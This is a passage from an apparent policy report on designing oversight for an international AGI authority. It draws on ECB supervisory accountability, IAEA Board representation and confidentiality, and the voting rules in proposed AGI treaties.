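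Independent courts can have the same effect even when the government objects. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whom it had not properly informed of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which executed one of the prisoners that August. If Congress did not write an AGI authority's decisions into American law, a laboratory might likewise defeat the limit in court, even if the president supported it.

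A single tribunal created by the treaty could give one answer for all members, and its judges could come from several countries. It could still be slow, as the Court of Justice took about 17 months to answer the German judges' questions in each of the two bond cases. The treaty could set a thirty-day deadline, which might be realistic if the judges reviewed only the authority's reasons and powers and already had security clearance to see its evidence.

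Germany's experience with the Unified Patent Court suggests that setting up a tribunal can take longer than any case before it. European countries signed the agreement to create the court in February 2013. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for preliminary injunction* (2021) shows that German judges were still dealing with complaints against ratification in June 2021. Ratification could continue only after they rejected these, according to epi, the professional institute of European patent attorneys. An AGI authority could start work with a temporary panel of judges to enforce its limits until the permanent tribunal is ready.

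National courts might still refuse to follow the tribunal, as the German judges refused to follow *Weiss*. The treaty could reduce the damage by letting them object while the limit stays in force. If a national constitutional court thought the tribunal had misread the treaty, it could require the tribunal to reconsider with judges from the members' highest courts on the panel. Some legal scholars have proposed a mixed chamber of this kind for disputes over the EU's powers. The German judges could have taken their objections to *Weiss* to such a chamber instead of ruling on them themselves.

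A powerful member could also disable the tribunal by blocking the appointment of judges. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments to its vacant seats. Under the consensus rule that Scher and colleagues propose for their US–China coalition, either government could do the same unless the agreement let judges stay in office until their successors took over. Even a working tribunal could not force a government to switch off a data centre, but it could establish that the government was breaking the agreement. That would make it harder for the government to present its refusal as an ordinary legal disagreement.

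## Parliamentary and audit scrutiny of ECB banking supervision

Unlike courts, which examine a decision only if somebody sues over it, parliaments and auditors can look into how a body works on their own initiative. The ECB has had to accept much more of this scrutiny in banking supervision than in monetary policy.

Since November 2014 the ECB has supervised the euro area's largest banks, 113 banking groups at the start of 2025. It can grant and withdraw banking licences, inspect banks, reject their proposed directors and order them to hold more capital. National authorities still supervise the smaller banks, and together with the ECB they form the Single Supervisory Mechanism.

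### Why supervision came with extra duties

During the financial crisis, governments rescued failing banks with public money, and some of those governments then needed rescuing. European leaders wanted a supervisor that would be less lenient with banks than national supervisors were with those in their own countries. But national parliaments could change the laws that national supervisors worked under, and moving supervisory powers to the ECB weakened that control. The *Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank* (2013) therefore starts from the principle that appropriate accountability requirements should balance any such transfer.

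Supervision also affects particular owners, unlike an interest-rate decision, which applies to everyone. Ordering one bank to raise capital can cost its shareholders a great deal. Amtenbrink and Markakis, in *Towards a meaningful prudential supervision dialogue in the Euro area*, add that success is hard to measure. The ECB has an inflation target for monetary policy, but its aims as a supervisor are the "safety and soundness" of banks and the stability of the financial system. If a bank collapses, the supervisor may have failed, or it may have been right to let a weak bank go.

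Supervision arguably needs fewer extra checks because the ECB has less freedom in it. The ECB applies detailed banking laws, which the European Parliament and the Council can rewrite. However, those laws also make scrutiny easier, since members of the Parliament can compare what the ECB did with what the law required.

Lawmakers could put the duties for supervision in an EU regulation without amending the treaties. The Parliament only had a right to be consulted on that regulation, but a companion law on the European Banking Authority needed its approval. Members delayed their final vote on the package until the ECB agreed to give them better access to information.

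Regulation 1024/2013 sets out the ECB's duties to the European Parliament in Article 20 and to national parliaments in Article 21. Article 24 creates a review board, and Article 26 covers the Supervisory Board, which prepares the ECB's decisions on banks. The 2013 agreement adds practical details.

| | Monetary policy | Banking supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU treaties, which change only if every member state ratifies | A regulation, which the Council can change unanimously after consulting the Parliament and the ECB |
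| Public hearings | The ECB President, four times a year | The Supervisory Board's chair, twice a year, plus one hearing on the annual report and others by invitation |
| Written questions | Members can send them, but the treaties set no deadline for replies | The ECB must reply within five weeks |
| Confidential meetings | The treaties provide for none | The head of the Parliament's economic committee can request them |
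| Appointing the head | The Parliament gives an opinion | The Parliament can veto the chair and vice-chair |
| Removing the head | The Court of Justice decides, at the ECB's request | The ECB proposes, the Parliament must approve and the Council decides |
| National parliaments | The ECB recognises no duty to answer to them | They receive the annual report, can demand written replies and can invite the chair or another board member |
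| Auditors | The EU's Court of Auditors can examine the efficiency of the ECB's management | The same, with agreed access to files since 2019 |
| Internal review board | None | A bank can ask for a review, but the board's opinion does not bind the ECB |
| Courts | The Court of Justice, though few private parties can sue the ECB directly | A bank can challenge a decision addressed to it |

The Parliament's veto gives it limited influence over banking supervision. The Supervisory Board drafts decisions, but the Governing Council formally adopts them unless it objects, and the Parliament cannot veto appointments to the Governing Council. Amtenbrink and Markakis propose requiring the Parliament's consent for appointments to the ECB's Executive Board, whose members also sit on the Governing Council, but this would take a treaty amendment. The chair of the Supervisory Board serves a single term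 of at most five years, according to the European Parliament's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions*, so the Parliament cannot reward or punish a chair through reappointment. It can approve a chair's removal only on the grounds that apply to Executive Board members, which do not include poor results.

### What members ask and how the ECB answers

In *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision*, the political scientist Maricut-Akbik studied 706 questions from 13 hearings and 283 letters between the Parliament and the ECB, dating from October 2013 to April 2018. In 111 questions, members only wanted the ECB's views on policy, for example on a bill they were considering. In the other 595, members asked for information 296 times, for a justification of something the ECB had done 216 times, for a change 73 times and for sanctions ten times.

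The ECB answered 335 of the 595 questions directly. Most of the others got a partial answer, a promise of a later one or a referral to another authority. But Maricut-Akbik found only one case in which the ECB changed its conduct because members of the European Parliament demanded it.

That case concerned draft guidance the ECB published in 2017 on how much money banks should set aside for new loans that borrowers stopped repaying. Members from several parties objected that the guidance exceeded the ECB's powers because it effectively created new obligations for banks, and the Parliament's own lawyers supported them. The members also complained that the guidance would apply less than three months after the draft appeared. The ECB reworded the passage that seemed to make banks prove they had set aside enough, and postponed the start from January to April 2018.

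Members succeeded because they worked together, had legal advice and were discussing a general rule. They struggled much more with individual banks, the subject of about 40% of all questions. The ECB has to keep information about individual banks confidential, so members often depended on the press. In 2016, for example, the Financial Times reported that the ECB had let Deutsche Bank count an unfinished sale of shares in its stress test, which estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession. Members sent nine letters about it, some with text copied from the article, and received nearly identical replies.

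It was also hard to establish who was responsible for a decision. After the Portuguese bank Banif failed in December 2015, one Portuguese member wrote 12 letters about the ECB's part in it. The chair of the Supervisory Board repeatedly referred him to Portugal's central bank, which had supervised Banif. The ECB answered 95 times that a matter was outside its competence. Some of these answers were plainly correct, since the ECB does not handle money laundering or consumer protection. In Banif's case, however, the ECB had approved limits on the bank's access to central-bank funding before it failed.

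One change in four and a half years is a poor result if oversight is meant to alter decisions. But the ECB should not necessarily have given way more often. Members from Portugal, Spain, Ireland and Greece tended to ask about banks in their own countries, and a supervisor that yielded to them might have become as protective of banks as the national supervisors it replaced. The count also excludes any decisions that officials made more carefully because they expected questions.

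Amtenbrink and Markakis analysed 13 hearings without coding the questions. They thought members were well informed and willing to repeat a question after a poor answer. But members mostly discussed the health of the banks and seldom asked whether the ECB was meeting its objectives, a difficult question because the objectives are vague. They considered the main weakness to be that the Parliament cannot act on its judgement. It cannot dismiss the chair for poor results or amend the regulation, and it does not control the supervisory budget, which comes from fees on banks.

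Exchanges have become calmer since then. The ECB (2026) reports that the current chair, Claudia Buch, attended three hearings in 2025 and answered six written questions. In 2017, members sent 52 letters with questions. The drop may reflect healthier banks, because bad loans were only 1.9% of the total at the largest ones. Much of the discussion was about policy. In March Buch told a Finnish member that capital requirements were not holding back growth (Agence Europe, *EU prudential rules do not hamper competitiveness of banking sector*). In October she argued for a more integrated European banking market (Agence Europe, *We need more Europe, says Claudia Buch*).

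The ECB took 2,549 decisions about individual banks in 2025. Almost half concerned whether people were fit to run a bank, and most of those were probably routine. Three hearings with about 25 questions each could not have covered even the controversial decisions.

### Auditors and the review board

The Court of Auditors, which checks how EU institutions manage money and carry out their tasks, can examine supervision more systematically. Some national audit offices could examine how their countries supervised large banks until the ECB took over in 2014. The Court's mandate covers only the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". The ECB read this narrowly and withheld documents about supervisory decisions. The auditors replied that they could not judge whether supervision was efficient without seeing how the ECB had reached its decisions. In January 2019 they publicly called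 on the ECB to allow full scrutiny.

The two institutions agreed on a memorandum that August. The ECB (2019) promised the auditors all the documents they needed, but required them to read sensitive files about individual banks in a controlled room on its premises.

In May 2023 the auditors published a report on how the ECB supervised credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. According to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023), they found that the ECB applied its rules inconsistently, took too long over capital decisions and was too lenient with the riskiest banks. Parliamentary hearings had rarely produced such a finding about the ECB's performance. Auditors can compare many confidential files and publish the pattern without naming a bank, whereas a member of parliament who asks about one bank usually gets a general answer. But the auditors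 cannot make the ECB follow their recommendations.

A bank can ask the Administrative Board of Review, whose members are independent of the ECB, to review a decision. The review board must give an opinion within two months, and the decision normally stays in force in the meantime. If the review board finds a problem, the Supervisory Board must take its opinion into account but can still reach the same result.

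The board issued 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025, according to the ECB's figures. It found eight requests inadmissible, supported the ECB's decision in 24 cases, and proposed withdrawing, amending or better explaining the decision in the other 12. That is a third of the admissible cases, a respectable share for an internal body, but ten of the 12 date from before 2020, and all five opinions in 2025 supported the ECB. Either the ECB's decisions have improved or the board has become more deferential, and the totals don't show which. The board also hears only from people directly affected by a decision, usually a bank that thinks the ECB has been too strict, while a depositor who thinks it has been too lenient has no decision to contest.

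### The German judgment on the banking union

In July 2019, the German Constitutional Court considered whether such safeguards were enough. The complainants argued that Germans had lost democratic influence over banking supervision because neither the ECB nor the national supervisors who work with it may take instructions from elected politicians.

The judges agreed that this independence reduces democratic legitimation. The German constitution expressly allows an independent ECB to pursue price stability, but the judges did not extend that permission to other fields, so the ECB's independence in banking supervision needed a separate justification. They accepted this independence because other arrangements partly compensated for the lost legitimation. Courts can review supervisory decisions, the ECB has to report to the European Parliament and the Council, and the Bundestag can put its own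 questions to the ECB.

The right to ask questions is a weak substitute for the right to give instructions. Judging by Maricut-Akbik's figures, questions mostly produce explanations, and national parliaments use their rights only occasionally. Courts can at least annul a decision, although judicial review helps banks more than voters. The judgment is more persuasive as a minimum standard, which independence without any of these safeguards would have failed.

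This could matter for an AGI authority if Germany wanted to join. German judges would probably ask what compensated for the Director-General's independence, and ISIA's draft treaty would offer little, because it has no court and gives parliaments no role. The Executive Council's power to recall the Director-General would count in the treaty's favour, because governments would keep more control than they have over the ECB.

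### Parliamentary scrutiny of an AGI authority

No elected parliament oversees an international authority, so other bodies would have to hold the powers that the European Parliament has over the ECB. The treaty could create an assembly of legislators from the member countries, give oversight rights to each national parliament, or set up a small committee whose members have security clearance.

| Power | Assembly of national legislators | National parliaments | Cleared committee |
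|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearings | Yes, through a smaller committee | Mainly with their own government's representative | No |
| Written questions with a deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes, with secret replies |
| Access to confidential files | No, it would have too many members | Perhaps for files about their own country | Yes |
| Appointing and removing the head | Yes, if the treaty provides for it | Only by influencing their government's vote | No, but it could report misconduct |
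| Audit reports | It could request and debate them | They could debate them | It could read the unpublished parts |

None of them could replace the review board or the courts. A review board would suit an AGI authority fairly well, because a limit on training could stay in force while the board examined a developer's objection. Unlike the ECB's board, it should also hear from people who think a limit is too loose.

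An assembly of national parliamentarians would be the closest equivalent to the European Parliament. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation concerned mainly with human rights, has one that elects the organisation's Secretary General and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. A similar assembly could approve ISIA's Director-General and require the Executive Council to vote on a recall. It could also include legislators from countries outside the US–China coalition's Executive Council, so that Indian legislators, for example, could at least question the people who set limits for India.

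Size would be a problem, because if 100 countries each sent two legislators, a hearing with 25 questions would leave at least 75 countries unable to ask one. In February 2016, members of national parliaments joined members of the European Parliament to question the heads of the Supervisory Board and the Single Resolution Board together. Amtenbrink and Markakis describe short statements from the legislators and rather brief replies at that hearing. But because both officials were present, it was harder for either to refer a question to someone absent.

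Some of the legislators would also come from countries without free elections. Chinese legislators would be unlikely to challenge their own government, and a bloc of such delegations might help remove a Director-General who had exposed cheating. The treaty could reduce this danger by giving the assembly powers that a minority of its members can use. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. If a tenth of an AGI assembly's members could demand a written answer or an audit from the authority, a majority could not block them.

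Unlike an assembly, national parliaments can threaten a government. If the American representative on the Executive Council votes to loosen a training limit, Congress can question the officials who gave the instructions and cut their department's budget. Denmark's parliament goes further in EU affairs by requiring ministers to get a mandate from its European committee before important negotiations. A parliament could require the same before its government votes on a new limit. These checks work only in countries with a vote on the Council and a parliament that is independent of the government. Direct hearings with the Director-General would also be unequal, since nobody can visit 100 parliaments a year and Washington would receive more visits than Nairobi. Requiring the Director-General to reply to parliaments in writing would treat them more equally.

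The ECB's five-week deadline for replies would be too long in an emergency. ISIA's Director-General could change a limit for thirty days, so a reply could arrive after the change had lapsed. For emergency changes, the treaty could require a reply within two or three days.

A cleared committee could see the evidence behind such a change, but the ECB's version is a poor model. The European Parliament and the ECB agreed that only the chair and vice-chairs of the economic committee could attend confidential meetings, with two members of staff on each side. Nobody may take minutes or speak to the press, and everyone has to sign a promise of secrecy each time, so a member who learned that the ECB was neglecting a dangerous bank could not tell colleagues or voters. An ECB official quoted by Maricut-Akbik said that nobody had used this procedure by late 2018. Committee leaders also hold other closed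 meetings with the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board before hearings, where the language is reportedly much tougher than in public.

The auditors' arrangement would work better for an AGI authority. Committee members could read the files at the authority's headquarters and publish a conclusion, such as "the evidence did not justify the change", without revealing technical details. They would need their own technical staff, just as members of the European Parliament needed lawyers to challenge the guidance on bad loans. If the United States and China still refused to show each other's legislators anything about their laboratories, both could accept auditors from third countries, and the assembly could debate the auditors' conclusions in public.

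Legislators would have the most influence over these rules before the authority existed. The European Parliament got better access to information by delaying a vote in 2013, but has had much less success changing the ECB's conduct since. Many national parliaments would have to approve an AGI treaty, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators voting would have to consent. These legislatures could refuse until the treaty gave them the right to question the authority and audit its work.

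## Unequal voice at the IAEA and in proposed AGI authorities

A national parliament influences an international authority mainly through its own government, so its influence depends heavily on whether that government has a vote. Most governments have no vote on the most serious question at the IAEA, whether a country has broken its safeguards obligations. The Board of Governors decides that, and only 35 of the 181 members sit on it. ISIA would have a similar council with fifteen members, while Forethought's Intelsat plan would give one country more than half the votes.

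### Designated and elected seats

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute provides two routes onto the Board. In the first, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. There are currently 13 designated seats. Designations last one year, but the Board can renew them without limit, and the United States, Russia and Japan have kept their seats for decades.

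The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years and may not re-elect them immediately. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, and Eastern Europe has three. The combined region of the Middle East and South Asia has two, South East Asia and the Pacific has one, and the Far East has one. The last two seats move among regions in Asia and Africa.

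Twelve members belong to no regional group and cannot stand for election. If the remaining 156 or so took equal turns, each would serve two years in every fourteen. The regional groups decide whom to admit. Kazakhstan had been asking for admission for three decades. In 2025 it announced that it would compete with the Philippines for the Far East's seat, and the Far East group then admitted it.

Governments argued about designated seats before the IAEA existed. Mayhew recounts that in 1956 India warned that a Board dominated by industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium argued that producers of raw materials were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without their contributions. Much of Belgium's uranium came from its colony in the Congo, which had no say.

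Belgium nevertheless had a point, because countries with the technology can refuse to share it and are more likely to accept inspections if they help run them. But "most advanced" is partly a political judgement. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt as Africa's most advanced member in place of apartheid South Africa, which had the larger nuclear programme. In 1988 a working group compared dividing the seats by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of raw materials and financial contribution, and concluded that relying on any one of these was futile. A later group agreed on the criteria for designation but not on how much weight each should have. An AGI authority that reserved seats for the countries most advanced in AI would face the same disagreement, since a ranking by data centres would favour different countries from a ranking by chipmaking or published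 research.

Elections don't guarantee fair representation either. In the early 1960s the General Conference, where each member has one vote, repeatedly failed to elect an African country to the Board. The Board instead invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". Fixed regional quotas eventually dealt with this problem better than equal voting had.

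### The limits of the General Conference

The General Conference can discuss anything within the Statute and make recommendations, but it can decide little on its own. It can send a budget back to the Board with comments and refuse to confirm a Director General, but it cannot rewrite the budget or choose the Director General itself. It also cannot designate the 13 advanced members, find a country in breach of its safeguards obligations, or overturn such a finding by the Board. On other matters, it can make a binding decision only if the Board asks it to.

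Since 2015 Iran has complained that the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" puts the more representative body below the less representative one. Britain replied that the Board is the agency's highest policy-making body, and the United States said that the 1999 amendment is the proper way to change its composition.

That amendment, which still lacks the acceptances it needs, would do less for equality than its supporters sometimes suggest. It would raise elected seats from 22 to 25 and designated seats from 13 to 18. The Board would then include 24% of the agency's members instead of 19%, but designated countries would hold 42% of its seats instead of 37%. The 18 designated countries could also still block a budget, which needs two-thirds of the votes, because 15 votes would be enough to block it if all 43 members voted.

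The amendment would most clearly benefit countries without a region, because its list would assign every member to one. However, most of those countries have not accepted the amendment.

The Board can change much faster when a powerful country wants a seat. In 1984 it recommended an extra designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", and China has sat on the Board ever since, although the amendment creating the seat took effect only in 1990. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries had been asking for more elected seats since 1977.

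### Nuclear powers and everyone else

A state's duty to accept safeguards depends on whether it has nuclear weapons, but its seat on the Board does not. Germany, Japan and Australia hold designated seats without having such weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other party must renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five accept inspections voluntarily and choose which civilian facilities to offer, and the IAEA inspects a few of these.

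This difference has a practical reason. Inspectors would achieve little by looking for diverted material in a French power station, because France may lawfully build weapons elsewhere. The unfairness comes from the treaty, which divides countries by date, so nothing a country does later can change its group.

The five promised in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the NPT set no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000. Most of that reduction came soon after the Cold War, though, and China has been enlarging its arsenal. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined.

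The treatment of India added to the resentment. India never joined the NPT and tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. In August 2008 the IAEA's Board approved a safeguards agreement that covered only the facilities India classed as civilian. A month later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate rules on nuclear exports, exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. This gave India most of the trade that other countries had obtained by agreeing not to build nuclear weapons. Supporters of the exemption replied that India would never have disarmed, that it had not spread its technology to others, and that inspectors would now see more of its reactors. They may be right, but countries that had kept their promise for forty years could fairly object that India had received most of the same benefits without making it.

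The case for the NPT is that it limited the number of nuclear powers. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries. Inspections gave neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil a way to reassure each other. Nearly every country also agreed to the bargain, and India, Pakistan and Israel could stay outside it. That consent is a strong reply to the claim that the nuclear powers imposed the treaty, but a weaker reply to the complaint that they have not kept their side of the bargain.

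A limit on AI training could divide countries in a similar way. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, countries could keep using existing models trained with more than 10^24 operations, most of which are American or Chinese, but nobody could train new ones. This is more equal than the NPT because the ban would also bind the United States and China. Forethought's plan is closer to the nuclear bargain. The members' project would build AGI, and other countries would get a share of the benefits in return for agreeing not to build it themselves.

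### The Board's votes on Iran

In November 2024 the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a comprehensive report on Iran. He delivered it on 31 May 2025, concluding that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote.

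The resolution needed only a majority of the votes cast for or against, so 12 votes would have been enough. The 19 governments in favour were a majority of the Board but about a tenth of the IAEA's membership. Members without a Board seat, including Iran, could not vote on the finding.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from weapons grade. UN sanctions returned in September after Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal.

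Rahman (2026), in *Iran Accuses IAEA of Political Bias*, reports that the Board went further on 9 September 2026 and referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. China and Russia again voted against, this time with Niger. Rahman attributes the result to aggressive lobbying by the United States and its European allies. However, the General Conference had replaced half of the elected members since the first vote, so the larger majority does not prove that any member changed sides under pressure.

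Critics blame the IAEA's staff as well as the Board. Yousry Abushady, a former inspector, does so in *IAEA report in May 2025 became pretext for US-Israeli attacks against Iran* (2026), an interview with PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. He argues that the May 2025 report revived allegations the agency had already resolved. In 2015 the IAEA did close an earlier investigation into Iranian weapons work, but in 2019 and 2020 its inspectors found uranium particles at two of the three sites, and Iran never explained them to the agency's satisfaction.

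According to Al Majalla's *Rafael Grossi*, some experts thought the report gave Israel political ammunition. That is plausible, although Israel must have planned an operation of that size well before the vote. A few days into the war, Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. That counts against the idea that he was making Israel's case, but he said it too late to influence the vote.

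In September 2026 Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, complained that governments use IAEA reports to build legal cases against other countries (Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026)). Governments are entitled to do so, because the Statute requires the Board to report violations to the Security Council. Bias would require more, such as a report that omitted evidence in Iran's favour, or tougher questions for Iran than for a Western ally with the same record. Outsiders struggle to check for either because much of the evidence is confidential.

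### A Director General running for another office

Grossi made such suspicions harder to dispel by running for UN Secretary-General while leading the IAEA. In a November 2025 letter, the presidents of the UN General Assembly and Security Council asked candidates with UN posts to consider suspending their work during the campaign. Grossi replied that the letter created no obligation and that, given his responsibilities, "I must continue my work". PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) adds that he did not answer a question about how he would keep campaign funding separate from his official work.

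A candidate for UN Secretary-General needs nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. All five also have designated seats on the IAEA's Board. The United States, Britain and France had drafted the resolutions on Iran with Germany, while Russia and China had opposed them, so anything Grossi reported about Iran could please some of the governments whose support he needed and annoy others.

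Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reported that Grossi, the head of the IAEA, came second in a November straw poll for UN secretary-general, with nine votes encouraging him and four discouraging him. Analysts expected China and Russia to oppose him because his plans for UN reform suited President Trump. Iran also opposed him, and that month its mission in Vienna accused him of issuing condemnations unevenly, according to Voice of Vienna's *Iran Accuses Nuclear Watchdog Chief of Picking Sides on Condemnations* (2026). The race was still deadlocked on 30 November after a tenth poll (Reuters' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026)).

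Ukraine and the EU objected when Grossi appointed a Russian official, Alexey Ferapontov, during the contest. No public evidence connects the appointment with Russia's veto, and Grossi may have made every decision on its merits. However, an official can favour different governments on different subjects, so complaints from both Iran and Ukraine do not prove that he was neutral.

He had a serious reason to stay, since the agency was dealing with Iran and the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. A deputy could have taken over the most sensitive work, though perhaps with less authority. The treaty for an AGI authority could settle this in advance by requiring its head to resign before seeking any post that member governments control.

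Reappointment creates a milder version of the same conflict. ISIA's Director-General could serve a second four-year term if two-thirds of the Executive Council agreed. With all fifteen members voting, six could block the reappointment, so a Director-General who wanted a second term would have reason to avoid offending that many governments. A single longer term, like the eight-year term of the ECB's Executive Board members, would remove that incentive.

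### The American majority in Intelsat for AGI

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget but has one of the 35 votes on its Board, so it has to persuade others. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle every ordinary decision alone. Another country that invested would receive profits and a seat on the board, but it could not outvote the United States on these decisions, however much equity it bought.

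For a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders hold 15 between them, but if their stakes were equal, at about 1.9% each, the United States and seven of them would have only 65.1%.

If China bought the whole 23% available to later investors, it and the United States could together pass any major decision. But China could not block one without the support of at least one founder. Even with every country sharing the 10% set aside for those in good standing, it would have only 33%, and a block needs more than 33.3%.

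As with treaty amendments, the result would also depend on whether companies' non-voting equity counts towards the total. If it does not, each share a company buys makes the United States less dependent on other countries' votes. If companies hold *c*% of the equity, the American share of the votes is 52 / (100 − *c*), which reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22.

| Equity held by companies | American share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for a major decision | Other founders that could supply it |
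|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 14.7 points | All eight |
| 10% | 57.8% | 8.0 points | Any five |
| 20% | 65.0% | 1.3 points | Any one |
| 23% | 67.5% | None | None needed |

If company equity did count towards the total, the United States would still need 14.7 points from other countries after companies had bought all 23%. Only 25 points would be available, so any six of the other founders could block a decision. The treaty's rule on counting company equity would therefore determine whether America's partners had a veto or no power at all.

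Forethought also proposes selling the 23% in stages. If unsold equity did not count either, the United States would begin with 67.5% of the votes and could choose the company that builds AGI before anyone else had a say. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that are merely in good standing might have no votes. That would remove another 10% from the total and raise the American share to 77.6%.

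Those countries would have very little influence even if they could vote. If half of the 10% were divided by population, India would receive only about 0.9%. New Zealand, with around five million people, would have twice as much if the founders' stakes were equal.

The separate two-thirds vote among the founders, which the draft treaty omits, would be a stronger protection. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others, and any four of them could block a decision it wanted. This would protect the other founders, but not countries outside the group. Enforcing the treaty is itself a major decision, so the United States could block action against its own breach with or without this vote. The other founders would then have to decide whether to use their shutdown switches.

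If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, as Forethought fears, its partners are better off with a veto over a few decisions and have little to gain from demanding equality that Washington would reject. But this argument only justifies giving the United States enough to make it join, not vote-counting rules that could take away the partners' veto without anyone noticing.

### Majorities in ISIA's Executive Council

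ISIA would distribute votes much more evenly, because the five permanent and ten elected members of its Executive Council would each have one vote. Under Article III of the draft treaty, a disputed emergency change to a training limit would expire after thirty days unless a majority of the members "present and voting" accepted it.

If only the quorum of ten members votes, six votes are enough, so the five permanent members need one ally. They can end the change without an ally, because a tie counts as rejection.

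| Members voting | Votes needed to keep the change | Allies the five need to keep it | Allies the five need to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Abstentions could reduce these numbers further if "present and voting" has its usual meaning, which excludes abstainers. With all fifteen members present, the five could win alone if six others abstained and four opposed them. This is a realistic possibility, since nearly a third of the IAEA Board abstained in a vote on Iran in June 2025.

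The five permanent members would often disagree, as they did over Iran, and the ten elected members could outvote them if they all attended and voted together. The danger is greatest when the five agree. If American and Chinese developers both lobbied against a stricter limit, and Russia, Britain and France hoped to catch up, the five might let an emergency restriction lapse while several elected members were absent.

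The treaty could prevent this by requiring a fixed number of votes. The UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen members to vote in favour, however many attend or abstain. If ISIA required eight votes to loosen a limit or end an emergency restriction, the five permanent members would always need three others. A restriction could then stay in force because too few members voted, so the treaty would also have to let governments vote remotely at short notice.

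Most countries would still rarely sit on the Council. If 180 countries joined ISIA, 175 of them would share ten elected seats with two-year terms, and each would serve two years in every 35. The Conference of the Parties would partly make up for this, because it would control overall policy and the budget and so have more authority than the IAEA's General Conference. But it could revise the treaty's annexes only on the Council's recommendation, so a country outside the Council could vote on a revision but not put one forward.

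## Confidential safeguards information and public scrutiny

Governments without a seat on the IAEA's Board cannot vote on whether a country has broken its safeguards obligations, but they can read most of the reports the Board receives. The public sees much less. Suppose an inspector at a reactor fuel factory measures 1,490 kilograms of uranium in a cylinder that the factory's records list as containing 1,500.

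### The path of an inspection result

The inspector records the weight, checks that the cylinder's seal is intact, measures the enrichment with a radiation detector and may take a sample for a laboratory. In Vienna, analysts compare the results with the factory's accounts, the government's reports and other information, such as satellite images. The missing ten kilograms may result from a measurement or clerical error, so the agency asks the government to explain them.

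If the explanation is satisfactory, the Board normally doesn't hear about the cylinder. The result becomes a tiny part of the agency's yearly conclusion about the country. The Director General would report the problem separately only if it were serious and unresolved.

Every member state can read the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015) includes data on inspection work in each country and its estimated cost. The Director General asked the Board to release to the public only the opening statement and a background summary, which mostly give totals. Inspectors carried out 2,114 inspections in 2014, and 704 facilities were under safeguards. In 118 countries the agency had wider inspection rights under an agreement called an Additional Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 65 of them, but could conclude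 this only for declared material in the other 53.

An outsider can work out from these totals that there were about three inspections per facility, but not whether the agency treats countries alike. Unequal numbers of inspections may be fair. Rockwood explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times if it is sure the country has no secret reprocessing. An outsider would need the figures for each country to check that the agency does this evenly. The full 2014 report is public only because the blog Arms Control Law posted it.

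McIntosh and Burr report in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said in 2015 that the agency's staff had often proposed releasing the whole annual report. If so, the governments on the Board are the main obstacle to publishing it.

### The confidentiality rules and the reasons for them

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute bans staff from disclosing confidential information, and the staff regulations extend the ban beyond their employment. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for safeguards agreements with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, also binds the agency itself to confidentiality. The agency may give specific information only to the Board and to staff who need it. It may publish summarised information on a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to publish it and the country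 agrees.

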